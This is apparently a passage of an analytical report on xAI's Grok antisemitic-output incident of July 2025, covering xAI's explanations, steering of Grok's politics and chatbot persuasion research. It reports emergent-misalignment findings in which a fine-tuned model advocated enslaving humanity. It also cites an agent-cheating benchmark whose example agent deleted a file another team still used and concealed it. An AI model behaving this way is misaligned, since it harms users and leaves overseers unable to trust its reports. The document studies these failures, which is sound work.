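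xAI had just called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", but a few hours after @grok came back, Musk pointed to the model. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, and had found it too hard to avoid both MechaHitler and a bot that was too "woke" for him. He wrote that there was too much "garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

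Both explanations can be true, since xAI was explaining what changed on the night of July 7 and Musk was explaining why Grok was so hard to steer in the first place. A model may have learned from a great deal of antisemitic text that rarely affects its answers until a new instruction makes it relevant. The instruction then triggers the bad answers, but how bad they are depends on the model. Musk's "garbage" may also have included the left-leaning material he had been complaining about for months, so his remark isn't a clear admission that Grok had learned to be a Nazi. Still, the two comments don't support the conclusion that the model had nothing to do with it.

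An experiment could largely settle this by giving the eleven instructions and the same threads to the version of Grok running on July 8, an earlier version, and a few competitors' models, then counting the hateful replies. xAI did part of this in its ablations, but its statement gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the three lines produced such replies in half of all cases or one in a thousand.

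### xAI's answer to Congress

A group of House members led by Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer put the question about the model to Musk two days after the incident. As Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) reported, they asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the replies reflected "biases or patterns embedded in its training data and model weights". (Weights are the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.)

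Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied in August in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. Lim called the incident "a bug, plain and simple", repeated the explanation about old instructions, and said the incident had involved no alterations "to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning". This is xAI's clearest denial that it had retrained Grok to produce such answers, but it doesn't answer the lawmakers' question about what was already in the model, since a model can be biased without being altered. It also doesn't explain the weekend's apparent switch to Grok 4, which would have happened before the update Lim was describing.

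The denial fits poorly with xAI's first response on the evening of July 8, when the @grok account said user feedback would help the company "update the model where training could be improved" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). The post is weak evidence against Lim, because xAI probably hadn't found the cause yet and may have been using stock phrases.

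Suozzi thanked xAI for a thorough response and warned of a "slippery and dangerous slope" if AI companies didn't guard against bigoted output. A group of senators had also sent xAI questions in late July, accusing it of recklessly failing to take reasonable precautions, according to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok’s Blatant Antisemitic Language on X* (2025), from Hickenlooper's office.

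No fuller explanation of either incident seems to have appeared since. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and its share sale filing warned investors that Grok's features could bring future lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and trouble with advertisers, Gizmodo reported. Babuschkin, who had answered for the February change, has left. In March 2026, after more departures, Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Some investors complained that the filing omitted this post, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

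### How much of this was trial and error

Marcus's charge holds up fairly well against xAI's own account, except that the July incident was not a trial, because the company never decided to try those eleven instructions on the public. Running experiments afterwards to find a fault is ordinary engineering, and a company that skipped them would deserve more criticism.

The charge of trial and error fits xAI's deliberate changes much better. xAI added the line about politically incorrect claims on July 6 and removed it on July 8. By the time it apologized, it had restored the line in a new version that asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Restoring it is at least consistent with xAI's view that the line hadn't caused the trouble. Musk also spent several hours working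 on the system prompt by trial and error. In the same week, when Grok gave another answer he disliked, about threats to Western civilization, he apologized and promised to fix it "in the morning".

The incidents show that xAI's staff couldn't reliably predict the bot's behavior from reading its prompt, and that the company's owner kept making quick changes anyway. xAI may still have had tests, and other developers may work differently.

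### The prompt repository since July

Publishing the prompts still had some value, because outsiders could see the July 6 edit on GitHub and argue about it. On July 15, xAI also used GitHub to show how it had changed Grok 4's prompts after two further problems. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only xAI and Anthropic were publishing prompts for their leading chatbots. Anthropic had started in August 2024, and its published versions left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

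xAI was less open about its other ways of controlling Grok. In May someone had asked it to disclose those as well, and Babuschkin replied "Good point". Two months later The Decoder still found little information about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

xAI's GitHub page, as it stood in September 2026, shows that the prompt repository was last changed on November 18, 2025, about six months after the company began publishing its prompts. xAI was still using GitHub, where it updated several other repositories in August and September 2026. It had also released newer models, including Grok 4.6, whose documentation Tech Dev Notes recorded in August. It is much more likely that xAI stopped publishing its prompts than that it left them all unchanged for ten months while replacing the models that used them. When xAI first promised to publish the prompts, Renée DiResta, who studies online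 manipulation, wrote that the move could be a positive step or "transparency theater that ends quickly".

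## Three points in dispute: the technology, the owner and the effect on users

xAI's explanations cover what went wrong on particular days. Marcus's warnings are broader and could be right even if those explanations are complete. A bad update can expose a weakness that all language models share, and an owner who had no part in the update may still be slanting the model in other ways. Marcus also assumes that a slanted chatbot changes people's minds, which Grok's posts alone can't show.

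### The technology or the company

Marcus is right only if the July failure came from something all LLMs have in common. If xAI is mainly to blame, other developers must have had methods for preventing such a failure, and xAI must not have used them.

The most striking evidence on Marcus's side is a finding called emergent misalignment. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When asked about other things, the model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity, recommended an overdose of sleeping pills to someone who was bored, or chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. About one in five of its answers to the main test questions was bad. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they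 needed insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was the same, so the apparent deceit seems to have mattered more.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the damage is broad but uneven. They tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of one that let a model learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere. They could also partly predict how badly a model would answer each test question after the narrow training by recording the original model's internal activity as it read the question. What a model has already learned therefore seems to affect where the trouble appears, which may be relevant to Grok because it learned partly from posts on X.

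Emergent misalignment is still only a candidate explanation for Grok. It comes from training, whereas the change on the night of July 7 was to Grok's instructions, and xAI denies that the incident involved any fine-tuning. xAI may have trained the new model on something that had this effect, but nobody outside the company has seen the training data. The behavior is also an imperfect match, because Betley's model misbehaved on harmless questions, while Grok mostly said the worst things to people who were inviting them. An instruction to copy the user's tone explains Grok's behavior more simply. A better test would be to remove the bad instructions from the July 8 model and ask it for ordinary medical or financial advice. Malicious answers would make emergent misalignment much more plausible.

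Zeynep Tufekci and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, think a prompt only nudges a model. Their view fits both of Grok's incidents, but it doesn't clear xAI of blame because, as Marcus conceded, most rival models did not fail this way.

Developers can evidently make a difference. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. Most argued for the theories despite their standard safeguards, which supports Marcus. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also an LLM, almost entirely refused.

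More recent tests also show large differences, though in another kind of behavior. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and the testers repeat each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

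InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of test runs, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, but the newer Gemini 4 Neon did so in only 8.0 percent, so results can differ widely even within one company. The test doesn't measure extremist speech and can't show what was wrong with the Grok of July 2025, but it makes it hard to argue that models built on the same basic technology must be about equally unreliable.

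Testing the July instructions on other companies' models would help here too. If most of them started praising Hitler, Marcus would be right that the failure is general. On present evidence, companies across the industry can't predict what a prompt will do, but the severity of the July incident looks particular to xAI.

### Whether an owner can steer a model's politics

Marcus's propaganda charge is true only if Musk can move Grok's answers toward his own views and xAI does so on purpose. The first condition is much easier to test than the second, as a discovery that July showed.

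On July 11, two days after Grok 4 launched, Willison asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Grok's displayed reasoning showed it searching the web for Musk's position and then X for his posts on the subject. It answered "Israel". The French news agency AFP also got Grok to consult Musk's views by asking it about colonizing Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025).

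Willison (2025), in *Grok*, doubted that Grok had a hidden order to follow Musk, because it readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned him. When another user asked the same question, Grok looked up its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

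xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, the company wrote, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis". It also fixed a related fault. When users asked for Grok's surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) records that xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and later added the words "even when asked".

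If this explanation is right, Musk's opinions got into Grok's answers without anyone deliberately adding them. A company that wanted Grok to copy Musk would be unlikely to tell it to ignore him, although the bad publicity gave xAI another reason to do so. The episode is therefore poor evidence of deliberate steering, but it does show that an owner with a large public record can influence a model that uses live search even when nobody intends it.

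In September 2025, The New York Times found better evidence of deliberate steering. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, through its API, the interface that programmers use. They added the system prompts that xAI had published at different dates to see how each one affected the answers. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok didn't pick either with the May 16 prompt but picked the left with the July 6 prompt. The reporters also tested a business version that runs without these prompts, and its answers were much closer to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

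By July 11, xAI's changes had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The edits moved Grok further from what Musk wanted on some of the issues where people most often complain of "woke" chatbots.

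The Times was testing the effect of prompts, however. It couldn't recreate the threads in which @grok had answered, and it couldn't be sure it was using exactly the same model.

Musk has continued to present Grok as the alternative to liberal chatbots. Miller (2026) reports in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that he called Grok 4.20 "BASED" in March 2026. But *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence on Grok's politics as mixed, since some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority of models and others find it the only right-leaning one.

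The result depends a lot on the method. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored their values from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about -8, but its scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models, so its average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A model like that may look conservative or liberal depending on which few questions a tester asks.

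Grok looked more distinctly conservative in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which tested six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election campaign. On a scale where +2 is strong support, Grok scored +1.40 for imprisoning children, against an average of +0.63 for the other models, and +1.55 for allowing the deportation of dual citizens, against +0.68. The other models also leaned toward supporting both proposals, but less strongly. Grok opposed introducing a third legal gender, which the other models favored.

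The largest differences came from a blunter question. On October 21, 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in each of 479 races. Convovo used the models' APIs with web search turned on, required a single name and asked three times per race. When the models named a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican 952 times out of 1,038 (92 percent) and GPT picked the Democrat 1,082 times out of 1,111 (97 percent). These percentages leave out several hundred refusals by each model, as the Taiwanese report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) points out. The ordinary chat apps refused to answer.

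Grok's 92 percent is not proof that Musk wanted the model to lean so strongly. GPT was even more one-sided, although OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to have no political bias.

Grok's lean seemed to depend on its searches. It used a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent, and X in 41 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). When the researchers turned search off for 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, concluded that GPT's preference was in its weights and that Grok's came from its searches. He may be right, but a model that refuses to answer may still have a preference, and three answers are too few to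 show what it is.

Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. Parikh suspected that these were hidden instructions, but they might equally be routine descriptions of the search tools. xAI could easily settle the question by publishing them.

The nearest equivalent to Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats, because Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians further right and the most liberal ones further left. It did not tilt its biographies of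 Republicans any further in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. This is hard to reconcile with Musk dictating favorable coverage of the candidates he backed, though he might still prefer an encyclopedia that makes liberals look more extreme.

So an owner can shift a model's politics, at least roughly. That doesn't establish that Musk is responsible for Grok's present lean, because its training data, X posts or choice of search results could each have produced it without his involvement. Outsiders could separate some of these causes by testing the same model with and without its prompt and search tool. They would need xAI's training instructions and internal messages to find out what the company intended.

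### Whether a slanted chatbot changes minds

In the latest version of the Cornell Tech experiments that Marcus relied on, more than 2,500 people wrote about contested issues such as the death penalty, some with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favored one side. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant held attitudes closer to its position. Most of them hadn't noticed the slant, and warning people about it didn't prevent the shift. These results are a good reason to take Marcus's fear of unnoticed influence seriously. But everyone in the experiments had to write about the issue, and their attitudes were measured right after the task, so the results can't show what a slanted chatbot does over months of ordinary use.

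Chatbots can be very persuasive when they argue openly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people competed to change volunteers' minds about British policies. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. In conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, the AI moved opinion about 13 points on a 100-point scale and the debaters about 8, compared with a nonpolitical chat. Among volunteers who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI.

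The AI's advantage came largely from volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A short @grok reply on X therefore lacks much of what made the AI persuasive in these conversations. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and found that LLMs were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Of the models they tested, Grok was the least persuasive and Claude the most.

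Chatbots can persuade people of false claims. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, with 3,996 Americans, models that argued for a theory raised belief in it about as effectively as models that argued against it lowered it. Participants rated the misleading version as more informative. But a later correction reversed the effect, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened it. An owner who wanted to spread falsehoods this way would have to let the model make false claims, and a later correction could still undo the effect.

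All these experiments put people in a conversation meant to persuade them. The closest test of what Marcus described is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

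Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make users listen to an argument.

This seriously weakens Marcus's claim that LLMs could become the most potent form of "mind control". Open argument works well, but people can recognize it and walk away, while the method he fears most had very little effect when people used the chatbot for their own purposes. Today's evidence doesn't justify the phrase, though Marcus was making a prediction, and better models may prove more persuasive.

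However, the experiment may understate the effect of @grok. Most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but Migliarini and colleagues found that X users regularly call on Grok to settle political disputes. Many others read the replies without asking for them. A slant across many issues over several years might also have more effect than eight weeks of slant on one policy. An owner who could move a whole electorate by even one point in the same direction could decide a close election. In practice, though, some users would already agree with the owner, and others would stop using a chatbot that kept annoying them.

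Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. This counts against the idea that AI already gives campaigns an irresistible means of persuasion. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a small slant in everyday answers, which would be hard to detect without an experiment.

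The most useful experiment would randomly vary the slant of @grok's public replies and follow both the people who asked for them and the people who only read them. Outsiders could run a similar experiment with volunteers on a test site, but only xAI could run it on X. Doing so without users' consent would be the manipulation that Marcus warned about.
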